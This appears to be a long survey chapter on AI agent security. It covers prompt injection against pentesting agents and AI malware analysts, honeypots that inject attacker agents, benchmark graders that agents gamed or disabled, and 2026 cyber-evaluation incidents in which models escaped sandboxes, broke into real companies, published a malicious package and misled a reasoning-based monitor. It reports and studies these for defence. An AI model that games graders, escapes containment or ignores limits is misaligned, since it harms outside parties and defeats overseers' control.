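Even a 2% success rate for prompt injection may be too high for a penetration-testing agent, which can read hundreds of replies from one target. If attempts were independent, 35 of them would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

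### Ordinary flaws around the model

Agents also have conventional software flaws. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning list ten published techniques for attacking AI tools, one of which works without manipulating a model. Anthropic had released a connector (a small program that lets a model use something external) for working with files in chosen folders. The connector didn't check file locations properly, so a request could reach files outside those folders. Cuckoo Sandbox had the same class of flaw in 2014. Checking the location correctly fixes the flaw, whatever request the model sends.

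Other injections succeed because the surrounding program lets the model's output do too much. In DeepSeek's chat service, an injection could make the model write a script that the website then ran in the user's browser, where it could steal the user's login. Sanitizing the output before displaying it would prevent this, even if the model followed the injection. An injection could also make Amp, a coding agent, change its own settings and escape its restrictions. Blocking the agent from changing its settings would prevent that.

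Imagining a careful person in the model's place helps distinguish the two weaknesses. The connector would still be open to abuse, because its check is wrong no matter who uses it. The attack on Amp would probably fail, because a person who read instructions on a strange web page to remove their own restrictions would refuse. None of these three flaws involves memory corruption, which fits the prediction that memory-corruption flaws will be a minority in agent software, but three cases are far too few to estimate their share.

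### Servers that fight back

Criminals use AI agents too, so some researchers have tried to protect servers by using prompt injection against the agents that attack them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a system that sets up fake services with obvious weaknesses. Mantis sends its injection only after a visitor exploits one of these weaknesses, so innocent visitors never receive it. The researchers also found that an agent was easier to steer once it had made some progress.

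The injection could trap the agent in pointless work that ran up the attacker's bill, or make it give the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis worked more than 95% of the time against the models of 2024. The researchers ran the counterattack only in controlled experiments because breaking into an attacker's computer raises legal and ethical problems.

A year later, explicit injection looked less useful. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) tested 15 techniques, most of which gave the agent false information, such as a wrong version number for a program. The techniques worked 55–67% of the time on average, depending on the model. Adding an explicit injection made most of them less effective, often because the model or its provider's safeguards recognised the manipulation. Even without injection, the researchers got all three penetration-testing tools in the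 study to run untrusted code on the attacker's side.

The researchers also protected 11 practice machines against PentestGPT, which failed to break into any of them. The defense can account for at most seven of those failures, because the agent had never gained initial access to the other four machines when they were undefended.

In the tests, adding a warning about the traps to the agent's instructions reduced the share it fell for from 84% to about 1%. But the agent also rejected 94% of the harmless material, which left it unable to do its job. A combination of several detectors did better overall, falling for 14% of the traps and rejecting 25% of the harmless material. At that rate, an agent that met ten traps would still have a 78% chance of falling for at least one.

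According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026), an injection by the security firm Tracebit cut the share of AI attacks that gained administrator rights from 57% to 5%. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, injection can still work very well against some agents.

Other researchers rely on deception. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. They found that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which cites their work, reports that agents keep acting on traps that their own output identifies as traps.

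The system in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* uses a language model to plan decoys from an application's source code. It then sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application. No attacker compromised a real target in the experiments that used these decoys.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) uses no prompt injection because agents are getting better at rejecting it. Its fake services offer credentials only after an agent writes something, such as a record of the change it wants to make. From that text and any model name the agent gave, the researchers correctly identified the attacking model, out of 15, about 90% of the time. They consider counterattacks like the one in Mantis unsuitable for general use because these amount to hacking back.

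These defences also affect legitimate testers, because decoys work the same way on an authorised agent as on a criminal's. A tester's agent may encounter an injection planted on a client's network to stop intruders. It may also break into a decoy and report a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist. Testers can reduce this risk by asking the client for a list of decoys and checking the agent's findings against it.

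### Malware addressed to AI analysts

Malware analysts increasingly give suspicious files to language models, and malware authors have started adding text meant to mislead those models. In January 2025, someone uploaded a script, now called FRUITSHELL, to VirusTotal with a comment assuring AI tools that it was harmless. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that over the next 15 months, researchers at Cisco Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four authors.

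A more elaborate attempt, in a program named Skynet, appeared on VirusTotal in June 2025. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes it as apparently half-finished. Skynet's author wanted an AI analyst to abandon its task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers tested the attempt on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. The researchers expected better attempts to follow, just as the sandbox had led to techniques for escaping it.

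Later malware authors tried other approaches. *This macOS malware can avoid AI analysis with gaslighting prompts* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes Mac malware that tries to make AI-assisted analysis show errors. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script contained a request that models normally refuse, apparently so that an AI scanner would stop reading before it reached the malicious part. ESET also mentions a malicious software package whose author repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times to fill the model's context.

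The Ukrainian case shows that the attackers expected an AI scanner, but not that one gave up. In the best measurement of success, Fetterman examined 84 samples from four malware families and found that the most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. These techniques are unreliable, but a comment is easy to add and can't break the malware, so malware writers have little reason to leave it out.

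Defenders have an advantage here over penetration-testing agents. An honest program has little reason to tell an AI analyst that it is harmless, so a scanner can count such text as evidence of malice. Fetterman notes that the text is always detectable because the model must be able to read it, but no fixed list of phrases will catch every wording. A scanner should also treat a refusal or an unfinished analysis as a reason to look more closely, and never as a clean result.

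In these samples, attackers have so far mostly tried to falsify the verdict, not to take over the analyst's machine. Check Point's researchers pointed out that some analysts let the model run commands on their own computers. A successful injection there could do much more than hide a file.

### Limiting what an injected agent can do

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning compare prompt injection with cross-site scripting, the flaw that let servers attack the scanners examining them. In both, a program treats someone else's data as instructions. They expect prompt injection to take years of effort to address, as cross-site scripting did.

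Comparing prompt injection to cross-site scripting may be too hopeful. A browser follows fixed rules about which characters begin a script. If a website converts those characters correctly, the text stays text whatever the attacker writes, and a programmer can confirm this without knowing any specific attack. Cross-site scripting persisted because websites have many places that need this fix, and developers kept missing some. Language models have no equivalent fix, even for a single place where untrusted text enters. Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions but can't rule it out.

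Several researchers have therefore turned to privilege separation, as Wireshark's developers did. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a second model between the agent and its tools. The agent reads the untrusted material and proposes an action, which the second model checks. The second model receives the user's request, the proposal and a cleaned summary of earlier steps, but never the untrusted material, so an injection there can't reach it directly.

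The checker first checks whether an assistant in this role should use the tool at all, then whether the action serves the user's request and whether details such as an email's recipient match what the user wanted. If a proposed action fails, the agent receives the reason and gets one more try without the untrusted material. This often lets the agent finish a task that a simple block would have stopped.

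The system reduced the average attack success rate to 0.65% and made the agent only 1.45% less useful. For injections in outside content, however, six of the seven attack styles already worked less than 4% of the time without a defence, while the seventh worked 45% of the time. All seven used fixed, hand-written text, so the experiment doesn't show how well the checker would stop an attacker who had studied it.

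Penetration testing would also be unusually hard for such a checker. An attempt to forward an email to a stranger stands out when the user asked only for a summary, but many strange commands could serve a request to break into a server. The checker can't identify which commands the server's reply prompted, because it never receives that reply. Restricting the agent to approved addresses also helps less than usual, since the hostile server's address is approved.

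Testers are safer assuming that a target will eventually hijack the agent. They can run it on a disposable machine, use a new one for each client, and keep other clients' data and passwords off it. The agent needs a key to use its AI service, but a separate program can hold the key and forward the agent's requests. The container in CAI's first layer provides part of this protection, although Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning warn that a flaw in the container software could let an attacker escape.

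A hijacked agent can report that a vulnerable server is secure even if the agent runs on a disposable machine. Repeating part of the work with an ordinary scanner would catch some false reports, but not those about flaws the scanner cannot detect.

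## AI benchmark graders that trust the agent's machine

Developers compare AI agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. The agent usually works in a container with files and programs. The grader then passes or fails each attempt, and companies publish the percentage of passes as the score.

SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark, takes its tasks from bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source projects. The agent gets the code from before the fix and a description of the bug. The grader then applies the agent's changes in a container and runs the tests that came with the original fix.

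SWE-bench restores the test files it knows about before grading an agent's bug fix, but it keeps any other files the agent has added. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) explains that one such file can make the testing program report every test as passed.

SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, ran its grader in the sandbox where the agent had just been working. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could get full marks by replacing a program the grader relied on, without editing any of the project's code. The false pass looks like any other pass, just as an altered Cellebrite report would look like a genuine one.

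### Full marks without solving a task

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, reported building an agent that exploited eight well-known benchmarks without solving a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on five of them and roughly 100% on a sixth. It also scored about 98% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a desktop computer. The article's headline counts six at 100%, presumably by rounding up the sixth.

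In May the team and a new co-author published BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build an exploit that gets the highest score without doing the work. The exploit can use only information and actions available to an agent taking the test. Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks and got nearly perfect scores on nine, including OSWorld. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only one group of tasks.

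BenchJack reported 219 flaws in eight classes, which the researchers had drawn up from earlier incidents.

| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs material from the agent as code |
| Prompt injection of an AI judge | The judging model follows instructions in the agent's answer |
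| Weak text matching | The grader accepts any answer that contains the right words |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader accepts a result that the agent could have written |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has rights that the task does not require |

None of these eight classes is memory corruption, which fits the prediction that memory errors would be a minority problem in agent software. This is weak evidence, however, because BenchJack was looking for these classes. AgentBench is stronger evidence because its grader ran part of the agent's answer as Python code, much as FireEye's Java decompiler had run part of its input, and both languages are memory-safe. The grader also had unnecessary rights over its host computer, so the flaw could have given an agent control of the host as well as a false score.

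The total of 219 doesn't show how badly each benchmark was affected. Isolation failures were fairly rare, but each tended to expose every task in a benchmark, while many gaps in scoring logic affected only one task.

An agent that can't read the grader's code finds it harder to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 tasks without showing them that code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, they succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks. BenchJack, which could read the code and look for a weakness the tasks shared, had an exploit that worked on nearly all of Terminal-Bench.

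### Repairs that left another way in

Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, then ran BenchJack again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified (a human-screened version of SWE-bench) and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The repairs were too narrow, as the first repair to radare2 had been. Wang and colleagues concluded that patches couldn't make up for a design in which the agent and the grader shared an environment.

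Three rounds of repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits. The researchers chose these four benchmarks because the first round had worked well on them, so the other six would probably have done worse. The repairs were the researchers' own experiments, not new releases from the benchmarks' maintainers.

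### Leaked answers and unprompted shortcuts

In all these audits, researchers looked for ways to cheat. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, instead searched the logs of its own evaluations to see whether agents had cheated without being asked to.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. CAISI's *Background* explains that the model's intent doesn't matter for this purpose, because the measurement is wrong either way. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, in which an agent finds the answer somewhere, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic check without doing the task.

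Some of the contamination was the evaluators' own mistake. CAISI discovered that agents had found the answer to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file that someone had accidentally left accessible. In other cases, agents searched online for answers or walkthroughs. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved three puzzles this way, and its older model o3 solved one.

In one case of grader gaming, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server hang by exploiting a particular vulnerability. It flooded the server with data instead, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding. In a coding test, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it disabled the check.

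CAISI found successful cheating in at least 4.8% of logs from its version of CVE-Bench, the benchmark with the server test, and in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, the collection of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, the rate for each kind of cheating was below 0.3%. In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), several AI reviewers scored each log. People then checked the cases of successful cheating they flagged, but the AI reviewers could have missed others.

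Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. Every model in the Cybench logs tried at least once to guess an answer, and some agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the tests, which the benchmark restored before grading. The low success rates therefore partly reflect how hard the graders were to fool, not only how the agents behaved.

Other evaluators have found much higher rates. Zhong and colleagues cite a finding that o3 cheated in 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Buntz reports that the rate reached 100% on certain RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring code. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current agents cheat.

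### Whether published scores were false

The Berkeley audits show that someone could have obtained a false score, but they don't show that any company published one. An exploit that works on every task also differs from the occasional shortcut an agent takes while trying to solve a problem.

Separate evidence suggests that leaked answers inflated some published results. Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder-V1, a model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the projects' saved history.

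Terminal-Bench's maintainers also reported, in a notice on the leaderboard's integrity, that three agents on their public leaderboard had access to answers or tests. None of the cases involved tampering with the grader. The company OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. It apologised, and the maintainers removed its entry. The maintainers also removed an entry from QuantFlow, which had uploaded the test files along with its agent and said this was an accident. A third agent, ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, and the maintainers rescored those runs as zero.

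*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the AI coding company Cursor, used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the projects' history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

The fall is much smaller than one might expect from the 63% figure. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix on about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 percentage points when it no longer could, so it apparently could have solved most of those tasks anyway. Dan and colleagues saw a similar result with a model that had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them with GitHub blocked.

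Even a modest fall in score can change a ranking. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's model Composer 2.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 when both had open access, but 3.6 points lower under the restrictions. Jain also found that Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point on either benchmark. Newer models seem better at finding leaked answers, although the size of the fall also depended on the prompt.

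### What maintainers changed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, partly because some SWE-bench Verified tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI found this flaw in at least 59.4% of the tasks it examined, which were ones its models often failed. (Wang and colleagues misreport this finding as tests that incorrect solutions could pass.) Three months later, BenchJack got a nearly perfect score on SWE-bench Pro too.

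Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a repaired SWE-bench Pro in October. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected defects. The project repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, mostly because of unfair or inadequate tests and faulty grading setups. Agents can now connect only to the AI model's server, and the grader applies their changes to a fresh copy of the environment.

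Blocking the internet would not have been enough, because some agents that could no longer download a fix altered stored copies of the libraries a project used or supplied forged ones. Those alterations could affect the tests without appearing in the code changes the agents submitted. Testing the submitted changes in a fresh environment excludes the altered libraries.

Under the new rules, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. A very high score alone is therefore not a sign of tampering, although a model may still remember some public fixes from its training.

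Terminal-Bench made a similar change in version 3.0, which runs the agent and the grader in separate containers. Reviewers also test each new task with an agent that tries to cheat. Agents can still use the internet but are told not to look for solutions, an instruction the maintainers call "surprisingly effective". Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because their solutions were public. The benchmark's version numbers now show when a grader change means old results need regrading.

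SWE-bench's maintainers have removed the later project history from its containers. That stops agents from copying a fix from the history, but it doesn't stop an added file from changing the test results. *CVE-Bench v2.0* announces two main fixes against shortcuts.

CAISI planned to adopt the CVE-Bench changes. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the agency will run coding tests offline but let agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites. In its logs, CAISI had seen agents use the internet for legitimate purposes in those tests, such as reading documentation. CAISI also now tells agents that crashing the server by some other means counts as a failure. It encourages evaluators to publish their logs. Outsiders had been able to use public SWE-bench logs to check how much the leaked history had affected earlier results.

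### How much a separate grader helps

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) measured the effect of moving the grader off the agent's machine. The researchers put the grader for each of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks in its own sandbox and copied over only the agent's output. Then they had a weaker model repeatedly attack and repair the graders. The table shows the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully at least once when told to.

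| Grader | Opus 5 could not read the grader's code | Opus 5 could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.3% | 100% |
| In a separate sandbox | 47.1% | 99.0% |
| Separate and repeatedly repaired | 17.6% | 71.6% |

Honest attempts succeeded about as often as before, so the repairs had not simply made the tasks harder to pass.

A separate grader still has to read files that the agent wrote. For one coding task, the first version of the separate grader copied the agent's whole project folder, including tests that the agent could have replaced. A later version copied only the file the agent was supposed to fix.

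The left-hand column supports the prediction that false passes cluster where an agent can change what the grader reads. The right-hand column is consistent with that prediction, because these graders still relied on the agent's files instead of collecting their own evidence. It also shows that separation alone gives almost no protection against an agent that knows exactly what the grader checks. Many benchmarks publish their graders' code, so an agent with internet access may be able to find it.

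## AI evaluation environments that reached real systems

When an agent fools a grader, the only harm is usually a false score. But during several hacking tests in 2026, AI models broke into computers belonging to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

### Testing with the safeguards off

AI companies release their most capable models with classifiers, programs that screen a model's input and output and block requests such as writing malware. They switch the classifiers off for cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack, because a classifier that blocked every attack would prevent that measurement. A company needs the results before it can decide which safeguards the released version should have. In Anthropic's tests the models kept their safety training, while OpenAI (2026) used models it had made less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

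Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that running evaluations with the classifiers off is safe only if the environment keeps the model contained. The environment must block every route to outside systems, the prompt must state which systems the model may attack, and a monitor must be able to stop the run. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one of these safeguards, the configuration of the environment.

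Cyber evaluations are also unusually hard to contain. They favour persistence and inventive ways round obstacles, and evaluators run them many thousands of times. If each run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in containment, 10,000 runs would have about a 63% chance of finding one.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an evaluation environment. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its own records. It examined 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and by 24 July it had found three incidents across six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the environment, and began contacting the three affected organisations. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The earliest incidents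 dated from April.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the access was on because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look.

In one exercise, Irregular had given a fictional company the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the answer in the simulation, found the real company, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of customer data. In another exercise, the environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours while an unreleased research model was still working on it. The model scanned about 9,000 other machines and got into one company's application. It stopped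 after concluding that the company was real. In the remaining incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Its first search had missed the incident, but it found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to end the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's evaluation harness made the command fail. It tried seven more times during the run, and meanwhile broke into an outsider's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

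Seven runs is a tiny share of the total, but the rate depends heavily on the test conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given its agents internet access for some very difficult hacking tasks. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10, in only 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The low rate in Anthropic's own records therefore probably reflects how seldom a model was stuck on a task and had a way to reach real systems, rather than how reliably the models held back.

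### The scanner that ran the package

Mythos 5 uploaded its package to PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it within an hour, but 15 outside computers had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

These scanners are analyst tools designed to run unfamiliar packages, and most of them seem to have done so safely. At one company, however, the package could reach working credentials and send them out, and the model used those credentials to get into the company's live database.

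Isolation failed here, as it did when FireEye ran its Java helper outside the virtual machine. A scanner that runs untrusted code should keep real credentials out of that code's reach and block it from sending data out. In July Anthropic thought the company's scanner had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. In September it wrote that the scanners used sandboxes. Both could be true, because a sandbox that contains live credentials protects the computer around it but not the credentials. Anthropic has not named the company, so outsiders can't check.

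The model was targeting a fictional business and hit this security company by accident, with no indication that the company existed. The Witty worm had probably infected some passive monitors in the same way, through packets addressed to other machines. Security companies collect hostile material from many sources, so they can become victims of attacks meant for others.

### JFrog's fixes and OpenAI's new controls

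In OpenAI's July incident, a previously unknown flaw in a third-party package cache let models out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face's systems.

The cache was JFrog's Artifactory, which stores copies of software packages so that computers without internet access can install them. OpenAI privately reported the flaw, along with others that its models had found. JFrog wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had released fixes for all its customers. It had already protected the cloud version, but customers running their own copies had to upgrade. ToolsLib (2026), citing BleepingComputer, counted eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the fixed release. JFrog warned in its release notes that an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack on systems that allow access without a login, a setting that is off by default.

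JFrog stressed speed, and wrote that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event". It did not specify which event. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the security team opened its first incident on 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage. The team closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Models had regained internet access by 8 July, and the activity continued until OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. A fast patch could not have helped against flaws that nobody had yet reported. JFrog's other advice, to assume that an agent will find and use anything it can reach, seems more useful for evaluators.

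The people handling the outage also lacked information that others at OpenAI had. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission, but the leaders of the July response did not see the significance of this.

OpenAI has since started moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes, including software that an agent could compromise just by having it process the agent's output. Wireshark's dissectors and FireEye's helper programs were vulnerable in the same way. New network controls should prevent one compromised component from giving access to the internet or other internal systems, and OpenAI continuously tests these boundaries with its own models. An automated monitor must now watch every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within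 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

In both companies' incidents, models got out through a supporting component or an open connection, which matches the first prediction. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal evaluations and found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case in which a model broke through the boundary of its own sandbox.

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

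Anthropic moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier that watches for escape attempts. When the classifier detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and resumed them with a set of practices for the organisations that run them:

- The sandbox has no internet access by default. It can connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside.
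- Before testing starts, the model under test tries to find a way out, with people supervising closely and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Someone confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- The prompt lists what the model may and may not touch. It says "You should not access the internet", not "You do not have internet access".
- A monitor that knows these limits watches the run and can end it.

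The new wording addresses a defect in the original prompt, which falsely stated that Claude had no internet access. That statement gave the model a reason to treat real computers as part of the simulation, and it didn't forbid any actions.

Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its past incidents. That is encouraging, but it designed the monitors after learning of three of them. OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in has a similar weakness.

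Another of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It reviews transcripts afterwards, including the model's written reasoning, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Malware authors have tried to mislead AI scanners in a similar way, by adding comments that say a file is harmless. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to evade oversight, but a monitor that relies on a model's account of itself can be misled whether or not the model intends it.

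AISI now requires a reason for internet access instead of granting it by default, and plans to monitor evaluations as they run.

### Shared suppliers

Irregular built the environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* cites the outlet's earlier reporting of "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and describes the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures. Similarly, AISI's policy of allowing internet access applied to its tests of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and models from both companies misused the access.

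A company that hires an evaluator depends on that evaluator's configuration, much as FireEye depended on p7zip. The evaluator may also serve the company's competitors, so one mistake can appear in several companies' tests at once. Any one company would find this hard to notice, and Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

### Harness failure or model behaviour

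In July Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". There was good evidence for this, since the models had been given a false description of their surroundings and told to attack. In three of the four incidents now known, something besides the internet access had gone wrong: a fictional company shared a real company's name, a target shut down early, and the command for giving up did not work.

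Experiments with Opus 4.7 support this view. Anthropic's researchers returned to points in the transcript where the model was attacking the real company, changed what it had just read, and let it continue.

| What the researchers added | Share of reruns in which Opus 4.7 still acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
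| A notice from the system that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already written that the company was real but had treated it as part of the exercise. More proof that the company was real therefore made no difference, but a clear prohibition was enough to stop the model.

OpenAI also found, in a test it built after the incident, that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. Impossible tasks seem to have contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

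Some commentators hold the people who ran the tests responsible. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* argues that humans trained the models to find weaknesses, ran them on a hacking benchmark and removed some of the protections, and that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next". This is a fair point about blame, but a company that is fully responsible for an incident may still need to know why its model behaved as it did.

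By September, Anthropic had revised its explanation. It said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their situation. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that they should stop, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a narrow task.

The best evidence comes from Mythos 5. When the model was shown the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, it classed 79% as signs of a real system. During the incident, it had clearly recognized such signs in about 1% of its actions. When researchers made it more obvious in another experiment that the package registry was real, the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued with the plan about as often as before. It abandoned the original route only when a message stated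 outright that the system was on the public internet.

Another result casts doubt on how much a better prompt would have helped. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. An instruction at the start of such a run may influence the model more than a later reminder, but it would also come far more than three turns before the model's later actions.

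Models also behave differently in the same situation. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure on impossible tasks. It instead released a version without that training, partly because employees found that version more useful, and now considers the decision a mistake.

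The improvement in newer models is hard to interpret. Every time Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused harm, they had correctly written that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested.

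Flawed graders may be part of the cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that let models cheat, then put it in a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident. The model attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the company's released models did so. Besides inflating scores, an exploitable grader may therefore make a model that learns from it more willing to break rules elsewhere.

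METR signed an agreement in September for an initial eight-week investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, but its findings do not appear to be public yet. Most of the evidence on both sides therefore comes from Anthropic, whose models were involved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written for METR about a separate document, the Risk Report, and relied solely on it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

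METR and the research group Redwood Research have published an investigation of OpenAI's incident. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had worked out how to communicate even though OpenAI meant to keep them apart. One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence, called the case a major warning shot. According to The Decoder, METR has also urged AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, including why the agents acted as they did.

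Neither explanation is sufficient alone. Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but how far each run went also depended on the model. Better training should reduce the danger, an option malware analysts don't have with their samples. But even the improved models did serious harm in almost a third of the simulated runs. Until that rate falls a great deal, evaluators need an environment that contains the model however it behaves.

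### A subject that looks for weaknesses

Earlier analyst tools faced attacks prepared in advance. A malicious capture file may exploit one flaw in Wireshark, but if that attack fails, the file can't adapt and target another dissector. Malware can search a network or check whether it is in a sandbox, but ordinarily only in ways its developer programmed. An AI agent in a cyber evaluation examines its surroundings, learns from each failure and tries something new. Because its task is to find weaknesses, it may also find them in the environment that contains it.

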